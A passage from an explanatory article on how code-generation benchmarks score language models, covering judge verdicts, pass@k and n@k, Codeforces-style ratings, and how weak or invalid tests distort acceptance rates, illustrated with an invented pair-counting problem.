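# Scoring Code-Generation Benchmarks by Acceptance, Test-Case Pass Rate and Runtime

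## How a judge turns a program into a verdict, a pass rate and a running time

Code-generation benchmarks measure how well large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, write computer programs. Many take their problems from programming contests. A contest problem describes a task in words and asks for a complete program that performs it. An automatic system, called the judge, marks the program by running it, so nobody has to read the code. This makes large-scale testing practical. In *Beyond Pass Rate*, Arefin (2026) collected results for more than 325,000 combinations of problem, programming language and model from the judge of LeetCode, a website where programmers practise on such problems.

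Programming contests began in the 1970s. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi and colleagues, 2022) described an early system that wrote contest programs, and by then the contest site Codeforces alone had more than 500,000 active users. The paper divides solving a problem into three steps. The contestant has to understand the statement, find an algorithm (a step-by-step method) that is fast enough, and implement it as working code. A program can go wrong at any of these steps, and running it does not directly show which.

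### From problem statement to verdict

In a problem invented here for illustration, a program receives a list of n whole numbers and a target k, and must count the pairs of numbers in the list that add up to k. The same number may appear at several places, and each place counts separately, but no place may pair with itself. The list holds at most 200,000 numbers, and a program written in Python has 2 seconds for each test. Real problem statements look much the same. For example, one Codeforces problem that Li and colleagues reprint allows strings of up to 100,000 letters, 2 seconds and 256 MB of memory.

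A statement also prints one or more example tests, each with its input and correct output. For the pair problem, an example might be the list 1, 4, 2, 3 with k = 5 and the answer 2. The judge marks submissions on hidden tests, so a program that only prints the example answers fails. Under ICPC's *Judging Notes* (2025), which govern the finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest, the statement gives the format and bounds of all input, and every test follows them. Contestants therefore know the largest input their program may have to handle.

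The judge first compiles the program into a form that the machine can execute. For Python, it only checks the syntax. If this step fails, the verdict is compile error. Otherwise, the judge starts a new run of the program for each test, inside a sandbox that isolates it from the rest of the machine. The *Judging Notes* of a 2025 regional contest in Japan, for instance, allow one processor core and 2 GB of memory. The time limit normally applies to each test separately, so a program that takes 1.5 seconds on each of ten tests meets a 2-second limit.

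When a run ends in time and without a crash, the judge compares its output with the expected output, usually ignoring differences in spacing. Some problems have several right answers, such as any shortest route through a maze, and for these the judge needs a checker, a program that decides whether a given output is valid. About 30% of contest problems have no unique correct output, according to *CODEELO* (Quan, Yang and colleagues, 2025). The pair problem has one right number for each test, so a plain comparison is enough.

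Judges give each kind of failure its own verdict. *Evaluating and Improving Large Language Models for Competitive Program Generation* (2025) defines a wrong answer as a program running but printing an incorrect result on at least one test, a runtime error as a crash, and time limit exceeded as a failure to finish in time. Some judges also have a memory limit exceeded verdict, while the ICPC counts running out of memory as a runtime error. A program is accepted only if it passes every test.

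A program may fail different tests in different ways, and judges have no common rule for choosing which verdict to report. The widely used Kattis judge runs the tests in a fixed order and stops at the first error, according to the company's *How judging works* (2023). The Japanese regional judge decides a verdict for every input and then reports one of the failures, without guaranteeing which. Jha and Jha (2026), in *Where Do Large Language Models Fail on Competitive Programming?*, reported the worst failure on a fixed ranking, in which time limit exceeded counts as worse than wrong answer. If a program prints a wrong result on test 2 and runs out of time on test 8, Kattis would report wrong answer, Jha and Jha would report time limit exceeded, and the Japanese judge could report either.

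Verdict counts therefore need careful interpretation. Jha and Jha found only one timeout among the 314 failures of two models in their main comparison, and concluded that the models struggled with logic and hardly at all with speed. But they ran each program on at most three public tests, with 5 seconds for each. Public tests tend to be small, and a slow program usually finishes a small test in time. The programming language also affects the counts. Wrong answers made up 92% of the failures of GPT-4o, one of Jha and Jha's two models, which wrote only Python. Arefin, who tested small open models in twelve languages, found that compile errors accounted for 63% of failures. The models differ, but the same mistake can also get different verdicts in different languages. A misspelt variable name stops a C++ program from compiling but causes a runtime error in Python.

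Stopping at the first error saves machine time and is enough for a contest that scores only whether a program passes every test. But a benchmark that reports the share of tests each program passes has to run them all.

### How input limits rule out slow algorithms

The obvious way to solve the pair problem is a double loop that adds each number to every later number in the list. A list of n numbers has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is about 12.5 million for n = 5,000 and about 20 billion for n = 200,000. The second list is 40 times as long but takes about 1,600 times the work, because the running time grows as n squared.

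Sorting the list first avoids most of this work. For each number x, the program can then count how often k − x occurs by binary search, which repeatedly checks the middle value and discards the half that cannot contain k − x. About 18 halvings are enough for 200,000 numbers. Sorting takes a similar amount of work to all the searches combined, so the total grows as n log n. For n = 200,000 that is roughly 3.5 million steps, about 57 times as many as for n = 5,000.

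These counts translate only roughly into seconds. The USACO Guide, a free online course for the USA Computing Olympiad, suggests 100 million simple operations a second as a conservative estimate. At that rate, the double loop would take 200 seconds on the longest list, and the sorting method a few hundredths of a second. The guide's rule of thumb is that an n-squared algorithm is safe up to about n = 7,500 and an n log n algorithm up to about 500,000, so an input limit of 200,000 is a strong sign that the double loop is too slow.

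Python makes the double loop even slower, though the penalty varies from task to task. On one benchmark program, Rua, Mersha and colleagues (2026) found in *PerfArena* that the median Python solution took about 51 times as long as the median C++ one. If Python takes a tenth of a microsecond per pair, the double loop takes about 1.25 seconds for 5,000 numbers, which is within the limit, and more than half an hour for 200,000. A faster machine or tidier code might make the program two or even ten times faster, but it would have to be a thousand times faster to finish in time.

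Problem setters usually leave a wide margin around the intended algorithm's running time. Kattis' *Problem Package Format* (2023) sets the time limit by default to at least twice the running time of the judges' slowest correct solution, and any solution they have marked as too slow must take at least 1.5 times the limit. The rules of the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a contest for school students, also describe its limits as generous, for example double what the expected solution requires. With such margins, a time limit can fairly reliably separate an n squared program from an n log n one, but not a good n log n program from one that takes twice as long.

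### Four programs for the pair problem

Suppose a model writes four Python programs for the pair problem, and the judge runs each on ten hidden tests. The list has up to 5,000 numbers in tests 1 to 7 and 200,000 in tests 8 to 10. The programs and their results are illustrative.

| Program | Method | Tests passed | Verdict | Time on the largest test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Double loop | 7 of 10 (fails 8, 9, 10) | Time limit exceeded | Stopped at 2 s |
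| B | Hash table, but pairs a number with itself | 5 of 10 (fails 2, 4, 5, 7, 9) | Wrong answer | Not counted |
| C | Sorting and binary search | 10 of 10 | Accepted | 0.40 s |
| D | Hash table | 10 of 10 | Accepted | 0.10 s |

B and D use a hash table, which lets a program find any stored item in roughly the same short time however many there are. D goes through the list once. For each number x, it looks up how many earlier numbers equal k − x, adds that to its count, and stores x in the table. The work grows only in proportion to n.

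B has the same two steps in the wrong order, storing x before it looks up k − x. When x is half of k, the program finds the number it has just stored and counts it as its own partner. For the list 3, 4 with k = 6, the right answer is 0, but B prints 1. Tests 2, 4, 5, 7 and 9 each contain at least one number equal to half of k, and B fails them all. It passes the other five, including two of the three long lists, which it finishes well within the time limit. Moving one line fixes B and turns it into D.

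A has no such repair. It would count the pairs in any list correctly given enough time, but passing tests 8 to 10 requires replacing the double loop with a different algorithm. A passes seven tests and B passes five, even though A fails at an earlier step in the terms of Li and colleagues. A fails at the second step, finding an efficient algorithm, while B fails only at the third, implementation.

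C and D succeed at both steps. They differ only in speed, and the judge's verdict is the same for each.

### Two contest traditions and three metrics

How much credit A and B receive depends on the contest. The ICPC gives none for a program that fails any test. All problems have equal value, and the team that solves the most wins. Ties go to the team with the fewest penalty minutes, which are the minutes a team took to reach each solution plus 20 for every rejected attempt before it, not counting compile errors. Codeforces awards points for each solved problem, with fewer points for later solutions. Under the rules set out by its founder, Mike Mirzayanov, the judge runs submissions on a small set of pretests during the round and on the main tests afterwards, and a problem counts as solved only if the program passes every main test. CodeElo, a benchmark by Quan and colleagues, applies the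 same rule by submitting the models' programs to Codeforces itself.

The IOI gives partial credit. Each task is worth 100 points, which the organisers divide among subtasks, groups of tests that often have their own input limits. If the pair problem had a subtask for lists of up to 5,000 numbers, A would earn that subtask's points. Models are now scored this way too. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) turned the six problems of IOI 2025 into a benchmark that uses the official grading programs and limits. Each problem has between 2 and 12 subtasks.

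Benchmarks have drawn on both traditions for their scores. The acceptance rate comes from all-or-nothing judging and is the share of problems, or of submitted programs, that pass every test. The test-case pass rate is more like the olympiad's points. It is the share of a problem's tests that one program passes, usually averaged over problems. A scores 70% and B scores 50%. Running time is how long the accepted programs take, often compared with a reference solution, a known correct program for the same problem.

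Neither kind of contest normally gives extra credit for speed once a program runs within the time limit. Benchmarks have more reason to measure speed, since acceptance alone may no longer distinguish strong models. Rua and colleagues gave 13 models 99 LeetCode problems, chosen because fast and slow solutions to them differ measurably, and 12 of the models passed on more than 90% of their attempts. Yet the slowest model's correct programs took on average 1.6 times as long as the fastest model's.

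### What "acceptance rate" counts

Acceptance rate is the most familiar of the three metrics and the most ambiguous, because people use the term for at least three different quantities. One is the share of problems solved. *Holistic Evaluation of State-of-the-Art LLMs for Code Generation* (2025) reports this as pass@1, the share of problems on which LeetCode accepts the model's first attempt.

Another is the share of submissions accepted, which is what Rua and colleagues report as 90%. The two can differ widely. If A, B, C and D are four attempts by one model at one problem, the judge has accepted two of four submissions, or 50%, but the model has solved one problem out of one, or 100%.

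The third is the figure that a practice site displays for its human users. According to LeetCode's *Start your Coding Practice*, each problem's page shows the number of accepted submissions against the total, as a guide to difficulty. (Each user also has a personal acceptance rate, which excessive submissions can lower.) The submissions are not a random sample of attempts, since users choose their own problems and can test their code before submitting it. Someone who submits A, then B, then D has solved the problem but has added two rejections and one acceptance to its record. The figure is therefore neither the share of people who can solve the problem nor the chance that a first attempt succeeds.

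Arefin nevertheless uses LeetCode's figure as a "human acceptance baseline" of about 57%, and compares it with the 23.64% scored by the best of nine open models. The model's score is instead an average over all combinations of problem and language, in which an accepted program counts as 1 and a rejected one counts as the share of tests it passed, where LeetCode reported that share. The gap between the two figures is therefore a poor measure of how far these models fall short of people. Arefin also uses LeetCode's figure as a rough index of difficulty, which is better justified. Models did somewhat better on problems with higher human acceptance rates, with correlations between 0.13 and 0.36.

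Which model ranks first depends on the quantity measured. Yi-Coder-9B-Chat had the highest average in Arefin's comparison, but Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct had at least one accepted program for the largest number of distinct problems.

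## Counting accepted solutions

### The all-tests rule

An acceptance score starts with a yes or no for each program. Each test counts as 1 if the program passes it and 0 if it fails, and the program's score is the product of these numbers, so one failed test makes the score 0. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) states the same rule using the test-case pass rate, giving a program 1 if its rate is exactly 1 and 0 otherwise. In the pair problem, A passes seven tests and times out on three, while B passes five and gives wrong answers on five, so both score 0. C and D pass every test and score 1.

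Because the judge also enforces the time and memory limits, an acceptance is evidence that the program uses a suitable algorithm, implements it correctly and runs fast enough, provided the tests are strong enough to catch wrong programs. A rejection shows only that the program fails at least one of these requirements. The score does not distinguish A's slow algorithm from B's misplaced line, or C's speed from D's.

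Averaging over many problems does not recover the lost detail. A model that always chooses the right algorithm but makes a coding error in half of its programs would have an acceptance rate of 50%. So would a model that makes no coding errors but chooses the right algorithm for only half of the problems.

The simplest benchmark score is the share of problems a model solves with one sample each. Even this score depends on choices that have little to do with the problems, such as the programming language. When Quan and colleagues let models choose the language, nearly all wrote Python more than 95% of the time. But every model they compared earned a higher rating when told to write C++, which runs faster.

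### Several samples per problem: pass@k

A model asked the same question twice usually writes two different programs, so benchmarks often draw several samples per problem. The usual metric is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k samples passes every test. (This k has nothing to do with the target in the pair problem.)

The direct way to measure pass@k is to draw exactly k samples for every problem and count the problems with at least one success. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's Codex model, warned that this can give noisy results. They drew a larger number of samples, n, counted the c samples that passed, and computed for each problem

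pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

before averaging over the problems. C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k samples that contain only failures, so subtracting it from 1 leaves the share with at least one success.

The pair problem has four programs (n = 4), of which two, C and D, were accepted (c = 2). With k = 1, the formula gives 1 − 2/4 = 0.50. With k = 2, there are six pairs of programs: AB, AC, AD, BC, BD and CD. Only AB contains no accepted program, so pass@2 is 1 − 1/6, or about 0.83. Any three programs include C or D, so pass@3 is 1.

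One shortcut is to treat c/n as the model's true chance of success and compute 1 − (1 − c/n)^k, which gives 0.75 for the four programs and k = 2. This is equivalent to putting each program back before drawing the next, so A can be drawn twice, whereas a real second attempt would produce a new program.

As a result, the shortcut is too low on average. Suppose the model's true chance of success on a problem is 0.5, which makes the true pass@2 0.75. Over repeated draws of four samples, the shortcut would average about 0.69, and Chen and colleagues' formula exactly 0.75. The formula can still be further off in any single set of four. With c = 2, it gives 0.83, while the shortcut gives the correct 0.75. But a benchmark score is an average over many problems, so a consistent bias does more harm than errors that cancel out. The two estimates differ most when k is close to n. If one sample in 100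 passes, the formula gives a pass@100 of 1, and the shortcut gives 0.63.

It is better not to compute C(n, k) directly, because it can be very large. Chen and colleagues used n = 200 and k up to 100, and C(200, 100) has 59 digits. Their code instead multiplies the terms 1 − k/i for every i from n − c + 1 to n and subtracts the product from 1. For the pair problem with k = 2, the product is (1 − 2/3) × (1 − 2/4) = 1/6, as before.

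Pass@k has to be calculated for each problem before averaging over problems. Chen and colleagues give three problems on which a single Codex sample passes with probability 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005, an average of 36%. With 100 samples, the model is almost certain to solve the first two and has a 39% chance of solving the third, so the average pass@100 is about 80%. Averaging the three probabilities first and then applying the formula for 100 tries would give practically 100%.

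### Reliability and reach

A high pass@1 means that a user who asks once will probably get a working program. With a large k, pass@k measures what share of problems the model can solve at all if it has many tries. The two scores can differ widely. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python tasks, Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one sample per problem and 70.2% with 100.

A model's average success rate and the share of tasks it solves at least once don't show how many tasks it solves every time. StepFun's *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) reports eight runs of the Chinese company's open-weight model on each of 89 command-line tasks. The model succeeded in 51% of runs. It solved 67 tasks (75%) at least once, but only 23 (26%) in all eight runs.

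Models can also rank differently on reliability (pass@1) and reach (pass@8). In Quan and colleagues' tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored higher than ChatGPT-4o on pass@1 (11.8% to 9.3%), but ChatGPT-4o scored slightly higher on pass@8 (16.8% to 16.1%). The pass@8 gap is only about three problems, so it is safer to conclude that ChatGPT-4o caught up than that it pulled ahead.

The rise from pass@1 to pass@k hints at why a model fails. If the careless model from above makes its slips at random, eight attempts raise its score from 50% to 99.6%. If the limited model misses the same algorithms every time, its score stays at 50%. The rise is only a hint, because a model may also find a difficult algorithm on one attempt in ten, or repeat the same coding mistake in every program.

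Sampling settings affect the comparison too. One of them, temperature, controls how often a model picks less likely words, and so how varied its output is. For one small Codex model, Chen and colleagues found that a temperature of 0.2 was best for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. More variety raises the chance that at least one of 100 samples is correct, even though it makes each sample less likely to be correct. A benchmark that reports both scores from a single set of samples will therefore show at least one of them below the model's best.

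### Limited submissions: n@k

Chen and colleagues describe pass@k as the score of an oracle that knows the tests and always picks the best of the k samples. In practice, someone has to pick the working program without such an oracle, and contests penalise wrong submissions.

Li and colleagues used a metric called n@k for AlphaCode. The system writes k programs for a problem and submits n of them, and it solves the problem if any of the n passes every hidden test. (Here n counts submissions, while in the pass@k formula it counts samples.) The system may base its choice on anything a contestant can see, including the example tests, but not on the hidden tests. AlphaCode discarded the programs that failed the example tests, grouped the rest into clusters and submitted at most ten. Its best version solved 34.2% of the test problems this way.

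The limit on submissions imitates the contest penalty. It also stops a system from submitting thousands of programs until one happens to pass the hidden tests. If n equals k, the system submits every program and n@k equals pass@k. Otherwise, pass@k is an upper bound on n@k, because leaving programs out can't add a correct one.

The pair problem shows that 1@4 also measures how well a system chooses among its programs. All four programs pass the example test, because its list has only four numbers and none of them is half of the target. If the system picks one program at random, 1@4 is 0.50, the same as pass@1. A better system could write its own tests. A list of 200,000 numbers would show that A is too slow, and a list with a number equal to half the target would make B disagree with the other three. The system would then submit C or D, and 1@4 would rise to 1 even though its programs were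 no better.

The gain from choosing among a model's samples varies. Chen and colleagues drew 100 samples per problem from an improved version of Codex and submitted the one to which the model assigned the highest average probability per word fragment. This solved 44.5% of the problems, compared with 37.7% for a single sample and 77.5% for the oracle. The selection rule therefore closed only about a sixth of the gap between a single sample and the oracle. In AlphaCode's notation, 44.5% is a 1@100 score.

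A published n@k score should include the values of both n and k. AlphaCode's results improved as k grew, even with the number of submissions fixed at ten, so a higher 10@k score with an unstated k could reflect a better model or just more computing time.

### How the number of problems limits precision

A benchmark contains only some of the problems its makers could have used, and a different selection would give a somewhat different score. The usual measure of this variation is the standard error. With one sample per problem, it is √(p(1 − p)/N), where N is the number of problems and p is the share the model would solve in the long run.

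Li, Liu and colleagues tested models on the 175 problems added in the sixth release of LiveCodeBench, a regularly updated collection of contest problems. If a model solves half of these, the standard error of its score is 3.8 percentage points, and a 95% confidence interval runs from about 43% to 57%. Halving the width of the interval would take four times as many problems.

Drawing more samples per problem helps less, because it averages out the randomness in the model's output but not in the choice of problems. If a model has a 90% chance of solving each problem in one half of the benchmark and a 10% chance for each problem in the other half, going from one sample to 16 reduces the standard error from 3.8 points to 3.1, and no number of samples would bring it below 3.

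Comparing two models on the same problems is more precise than these figures suggest, since an unusually hard selection lowers both scores. The difference between their scores depends only on the problems that one model solves and the other doesn't. Suppose the first model alone solves 8 of the 175 problems and the second alone solves 4, so the first leads by 2.3 points. This is weak evidence that the first model is better, because if the two were equally good, the first would still do at least this well about 19% of the time, the chance of 8 or more heads in 12 coin tosses. Readers need results for each problem to make this check, but many leaderboards publish only totals.

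### From acceptances to a rating

The percentage of problems solved does not account for their difficulty or show how a model compares with people. Some benchmarks therefore convert accepted solutions into a rating on the scale that Codeforces uses for its contestants. The scale follows the Elo system from chess, in which a contestant rated 400 points above another has 10-to-1 odds of finishing ahead.

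Quan and colleagues' CodeElo gives a model every problem in a past contest and up to eight attempts at each. It adds up the points for the solved problems, subtracts penalties for failed attempts before each success, and finds the place m that the model would have taken among the human contestants. It then looks for the rating r that fits this place:

m = the sum, over all human contestants i, of 1 / (1 + 10^((r − rᵢ)/400))

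Here rᵢ is the rating of contestant i. Each term is the chance that contestant i finishes ahead of a player rated r, so the sum is the number of people expected to finish ahead. The expected place is one more than this sum, but in a contest with thousands of people the difference matters only near the top. The sum falls as r rises, so a computer can find r by binary search. In a simplified contest with 1,000 people all rated 1,500, a model in 240th place would get a rating of about 1,700, since each person would then have a 24% chance of beating it.

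A rating from a single contest is imprecise. For most models, the rating varied between contests with a standard deviation of 300 to 500 points, because solving one more problem can move a model up many places. Quan and colleagues averaged ratings over 54 contests, which reduced the uncertainty to around 50 points. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), which describes a family of Nvidia models, reports an extreme case in which one model was rated above 2,600 in one round and below 1,000 in another, where it failed every problem.

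According to Quan and colleagues, Codeforces instead moves a contestant's rating halfway towards the latest result after each contest, so the last contest always has half the weight. Treating every contest as independent and taking a plain average gives a steadier number.

The result also depends on several assumptions. CodeElo assumes that a model submits within the first minute and applies no time penalty. Since Codeforces gives fewer points for later solutions, the model gets nearly full points for everything it solves and ranks above a person who solves the same problems an hour later. The rating therefore partly rewards fast writing. However, the limit of eight attempts may lower the rating slightly, since people can submit more often.

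The order of the attempts also matters, as *When Elo Lies* (2026) points out. If a model submits the four programs for the pair problem in the order A, B, C, D, it has two failures before its first success, but it has none if it starts with C. *Nemotron-Cascade* accounts for this by basing the penalty on the expected number of failures, at 50 points each in regular rounds. Averaged over all orders, the four programs have two-thirds of a failure before the first success, so the penalty would be about 33 points.

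The choice of contests can shift a rating by hundreds of points. Codeforces sorts its contests into divisions by difficulty, and OpenAI's o1-mini, the strongest model in CodeElo's first results, had a rating of 1,197 in the hardest contests tested and 1,906 in one of the easier divisions. Its overall rating of 1,578 was an average over this mix of contests. *Solvita* (2026), which uses a similar method, therefore presents its figures as estimates, not official Codeforces ratings.

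Percentiles need the same care because they depend on who is in the comparison. AlphaCode's estimated rating of 1,238 placed it above 72% of users who had entered a contest in the previous six months. In the table of all rated participants that Quan and colleagues compiled in November 2024, the same rating is around the 61st percentile.

*LiveCodeBench Pro* (2025) rates models using problem difficulties instead of contest standings. Codeforces assigns each problem a difficulty such that a contestant with an equal rating has a 50% chance of solving it. The benchmark finds the most probable rating for a model given these difficulties and the model's acceptances and rejections, ignoring time and penalties. When models attempt the same problems equally often, the Elo formula makes this estimate depend only on the total number of acceptances. The rating then ranks the models exactly as their acceptance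 rates do, though on a scale that allows comparison with people. According to the paper, the method rewards a model for solving harder problems even if its acceptance rate is the same as another's, but this is true only if the two models faced different problems.

### When models solve nearly everything

The best models now solve every problem in some of the hardest contests. In 2026, the Japanese contest site AtCoder let an OpenAI system compete in an exhibition match against the human finalists of its World Tour Finals. The algorithm contest had five problems, worth 900, 900, 1,500, 2,500 and 2,500 points, according to AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Algorithm* (2026). The system solved all five and scored 8,300 points, while the best human scored 4,300, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026). It solved two problems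 that none of the 12 human finalists solved in the seven hours available, according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026).

After two hours and several failed attempts, the system had still not solved the last two problems, and the fourth took it about three hours. CodeElo assumes that models answer within a minute, which would be badly wrong here. Borys Minaiev, who works on reasoning models at OpenAI, said that the system had typically solved all the problems in earlier contests in under an hour, and that OpenAI could not have solved most of the new ones six months earlier.

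Other contests show the same trend. An OpenAI system solved all 12 problems of the 2025 ICPC finals, and *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ginsburg, 2026) reports a higher score than the best human's at IOI 2026. Scores on ordinary benchmarks are also approaching the maximum, as the PerfArena results showed. *Step 3.5 Flash* reports 86.4% on a recent LiveCodeBench set for a model that is small by current standards.

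Five problems are too few to estimate a success rate. A system that solved only 55% of such problems in the long run would have about a 1 in 20 chance of solving all five. More importantly, a perfect score leaves no room to measure further progress or to distinguish between two systems that both achieve one.

The same happens in large problem sets, because a problem that every model solves adds the same amount to every score. Under the Elo formula, two models rated 2,700 and 3,100 would solve 99.9% and 99.99% of problems rated 1,500. On 400 such problems, they would miss an average of 0.4 and 0.04, so both would usually score 100%. On a problem rated 2,900, their chances of success would be 24% and 76%. A handful of hard problems can therefore separate strong models better than hundreds of easy ones. When scores are close to 100%, the few remaining failures may also reflect faulty tests as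 much as differences between the models.

Scores approach 100% sooner when models are allowed more attempts. A model that succeeds on 90% of its attempts at every problem has a pass@4 of 99.99%, so pass@1 remains useful for comparing strong models for longer.

Converting acceptances into a rating does not remove the ceiling either. In the simplified contest with 1,000 people rated 1,500, CodeElo's formula gives the winner a rating of about 2,700, however large the margin of victory. With 10,000 such people, the winner's rating would be about 3,100. Once a model wins every contest, its rating depends on the size and strength of the human field, not on how good the model is. This especially affects Codeforces' Division 2, where only people rated up to 2,100 compete for rating points.

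## Choosing tests and time limits that make acceptance mean correct

Every score based on acceptances depends on the judge's verdicts being right. A judge can err by accepting a program that is wrong or too slow, or by rejecting one that is correct. Contest organisers work hard on tests that prevent both errors, but Codeforces and some other large contest sites do not release their full tests, so benchmark makers often have to produce their own.

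### How weak tests raise a score

Suppose a benchmark has only tests 1 to 7 of the pair problem. Their lists have at most 5,000 numbers, so A's double loop finishes in time and the judge accepts A as well as C and D. Acceptance rises from 2 of 4 programs to 3 of 4. A is now a slow positive, a program that gives right answers and passes because the tests are too small, but is too slow for the longest lists the statement allows.

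With only tests 1, 3 and 6, the judge accepts B too, since none of those lists contains a number equal to half of k. B is a false positive because it prints wrong answers on some valid inputs, but not on these three. All four programs now pass, so pass@1 doubles from 0.50 to 1 even though the programs haven't changed.

More tests help only if they are the right ones. Only a long list will catch A, however many short ones are tried. Catching B takes a list that contains half of k, and the two-number list 3, 4 with k = 6 is enough. Random tests rarely contain that value. If the numbers range up to a billion, a random list of 5,000 has about a 1 in 200,000 chance of including any particular value, so a thousand such tests would probably all miss B's mistake.

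The average number of tests per problem can also hide problems that have very few. *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing* (2026) reports that LiveCodeBench problems have between 2 and 45 tests, with a median of 22.

### What two audits found

Li and colleagues checked by hand how often benchmarks accepted bad programs. For each benchmark, they picked 50 problems whose tests a small version of AlphaCode had passed, and read one accepted program for each. They covered HumanEval, the larger benchmark APPS, and their own CodeContests, which they audited both before and after adding tests and removing poorly tested problems.

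| Benchmark | Tests per problem | Samples per problem | Wrong | Wrong or too slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APPS | 21 | 10,000 | 60% | 70% |
| HumanEval | 8 | 200 | 30% | No time limit on most problems |
| CodeContests, raw | 12 | 1,000,000 | 62% | 88% |
| CodeContests, repaired | 204 | 1,000,000 | 4% | 46% |

The repairs removed most of the wrong programs, but nearly half of the accepted programs were still bad, almost all because they were too slow. Slow programs probably passed because the collection lacked long inputs, since Codeforces truncates tests longer than about 400 characters. The added tests were small variations on existing ones and did little to fix this. Such a collection would not include a list of 200,000 numbers, so A would pass.

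Each row covers only 50 programs, so the 60% for APPS has a margin of error of about 14 points either way and does not differ reliably from the 62% for raw CodeContests. The 4% comes from two programs, and the true rate could be from under 1% to about 14%. Still, the fall from 62% to 4% is too large to be chance. None of this affects AlphaCode's Codeforces rating, because Codeforces' own judge marked the programs used for that rating.

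Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2021) introduced the APPS benchmark in *Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS* and put its false positive rate at under 1%. They looked at the problems with the fewest tests, where a lucky pass is most likely, especially if the only possible answers are YES and NO. Their model, GPT-Neo, passed both tests on 12 of 890 two-test problems, but they checked the 12 programs by hand and found that 8 were wrong. The model passed 6 of the problems with three tests, and one of those programs was wrong.

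The two papers use different denominators for the false positive rate. Hendrycks and colleagues divided the 8 false positives by all 886 wrong programs (890 − 4), which gives 0.9%. Li and colleagues divided by the number of accepted programs. Their method gives 8 of 12, or 67%, for the two-test problems, which is close to the 60% they reported for APPS.

Someone judging a score needs to know what share of the accepted programs are wrong. GPT-Neo's acceptance rate on the two-test problems was 1.3%, but it had solved only 0.4% of them, so the weak tests tripled its score. The tests accepted wrong programs less than 1% of the time, but GPT-Neo wrote so few correct programs that most of the accepted ones were wrong.

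The same tests would accept fewer wrong programs from a stronger model, because it would write fewer of them. If a model solved 80% of the problems and 0.9% of its wrong programs passed, only about 0.2% of its accepted programs would be wrong. However, more than 0.9% of a stronger model's wrong programs would probably pass, because they may fail only in a few unusual cases, whereas a weak model's tend to fail immediately.

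### Why more samples bring more false positives

More samples give a model more chances to pass by luck. If each wrong program has a chance f of passing the tests, the chance that at least one of k wrong programs passes is 1 − (1 − f)^k. With f = 0.9%, that chance is 0.9% for one sample, 9% for ten and 60% for a hundred. A benchmark that reported pass@100 would therefore credit the model with more than half of the problems it cannot solve.

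Weak tests inflate pass@k more than pass@1, though the amount varies by problem. For example, a YES-or-NO question with two tests is far easier to pass by luck than one that asks for a large number. Limiting submissions, as in n@k, reduces the inflation.

This also makes the rates in Li and colleagues' audit hard to compare. They drew 10,000 samples per problem for APPS and only 200 for HumanEval, so HumanEval's lower rate may partly reflect the smaller sample. The repaired CodeContests had the lowest rate, 4%, even with a million samples per problem, which makes that result more impressive.

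### Grading a set of tests

One way to grade a problem's tests is to run them on programs that are already known to be correct or bad. *AetherCode* (2025), a benchmark of 456 problems from olympiads and university contests, uses two rates:

true positive rate = correct programs accepted / all correct programs

true negative rate = bad programs rejected / all bad programs

A low true negative rate means the tests miss mistakes, and a low true positive rate means something is wrong with the tests, the checker or the time limit. The 0.9% that Hendrycks and colleagues calculated is 1 minus the true negative rate.

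For the pair problem, the correct programs are C and D, and the bad ones are A and B.

| Tests | Accepted | True positive rate | True negative rate | Bad share of accepted programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | C, D | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| 1 to 7 | A, C, D | 100% | 50% | 33% |
| 1, 3 and 6 | A, B, C, D | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| All ten, on a machine six times slower | D | 50% | 100% | 0% |

In the last row, C takes 2.4 seconds on the largest test and fails. This is a false negative because C meets the limit on the intended machine.

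The two rates also show how faulty verdicts distort a benchmark score. If p is the share of a model's programs that are really correct, then

acceptance rate = p × true positive rate + (1 − p) × (1 − true negative rate)

Suppose the true positive rate is 95% and the true negative rate is 90%. A model that writes correct programs 50% of the time scores 52.5%, and one that does so 60% of the time scores 61%. Both scores are close to the true percentages because the two kinds of error nearly cancel out, but the gap between the models shrinks from 10 points to 8.5.

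For the strongest models, most scoring errors are false negatives. A model with 98% correct programs would score about 93%, and nearly three-quarters of its rejected programs would be correct. Even a perfect model would score only 95%. Comparisons of the best models therefore depend mostly on the true positive rate, which gets less attention than false positives do.

### Changing existing tests

Li and colleagues produced the extra CodeContests tests by mutating existing inputs with small random changes, such as adding 1 to a number or swapping two characters. They ran 30 correct programs on each new input and kept it only if all the outputs agreed. They stopped after 200 new tests or 10 hours of processor time per problem. They kept a problem in the validation and test sets only if it had at least five hidden or generated tests with at least two different outputs, so that a program that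 always prints YES could not pass.

Mutating an input can break the rules in the problem statement. Suppose each input for the pair problem starts with n, the length of the list. A mutation might change n from 4 to 5 but leave only four numbers in the list. A correct program that tries to read five numbers would crash, and the judge would reject it.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *CodeContests+* that such invalid tests were common. They had a language model write a validator for each problem, a program that checks whether an input obeys the problem statement. Only 67% of the 1.18 million generated tests in CodeContests passed. Agreement among 30 correct programs had not excluded the invalid tests, perhaps because programs can agree on a meaningless answer.

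They then ran CodeContests' tests on human submissions with known verdicts. On more than 4,000 of 10,166 problems, the tests rejected at least 90% of the correct programs. The two main causes were invalid inputs and missing checkers. Most of these problems are in CodeContests' training set, so the finding does not show that its 165 test problems are equally bad. But training on the faulty problems would penalize a model for nearly every correct answer.

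### Writing new tests with language models

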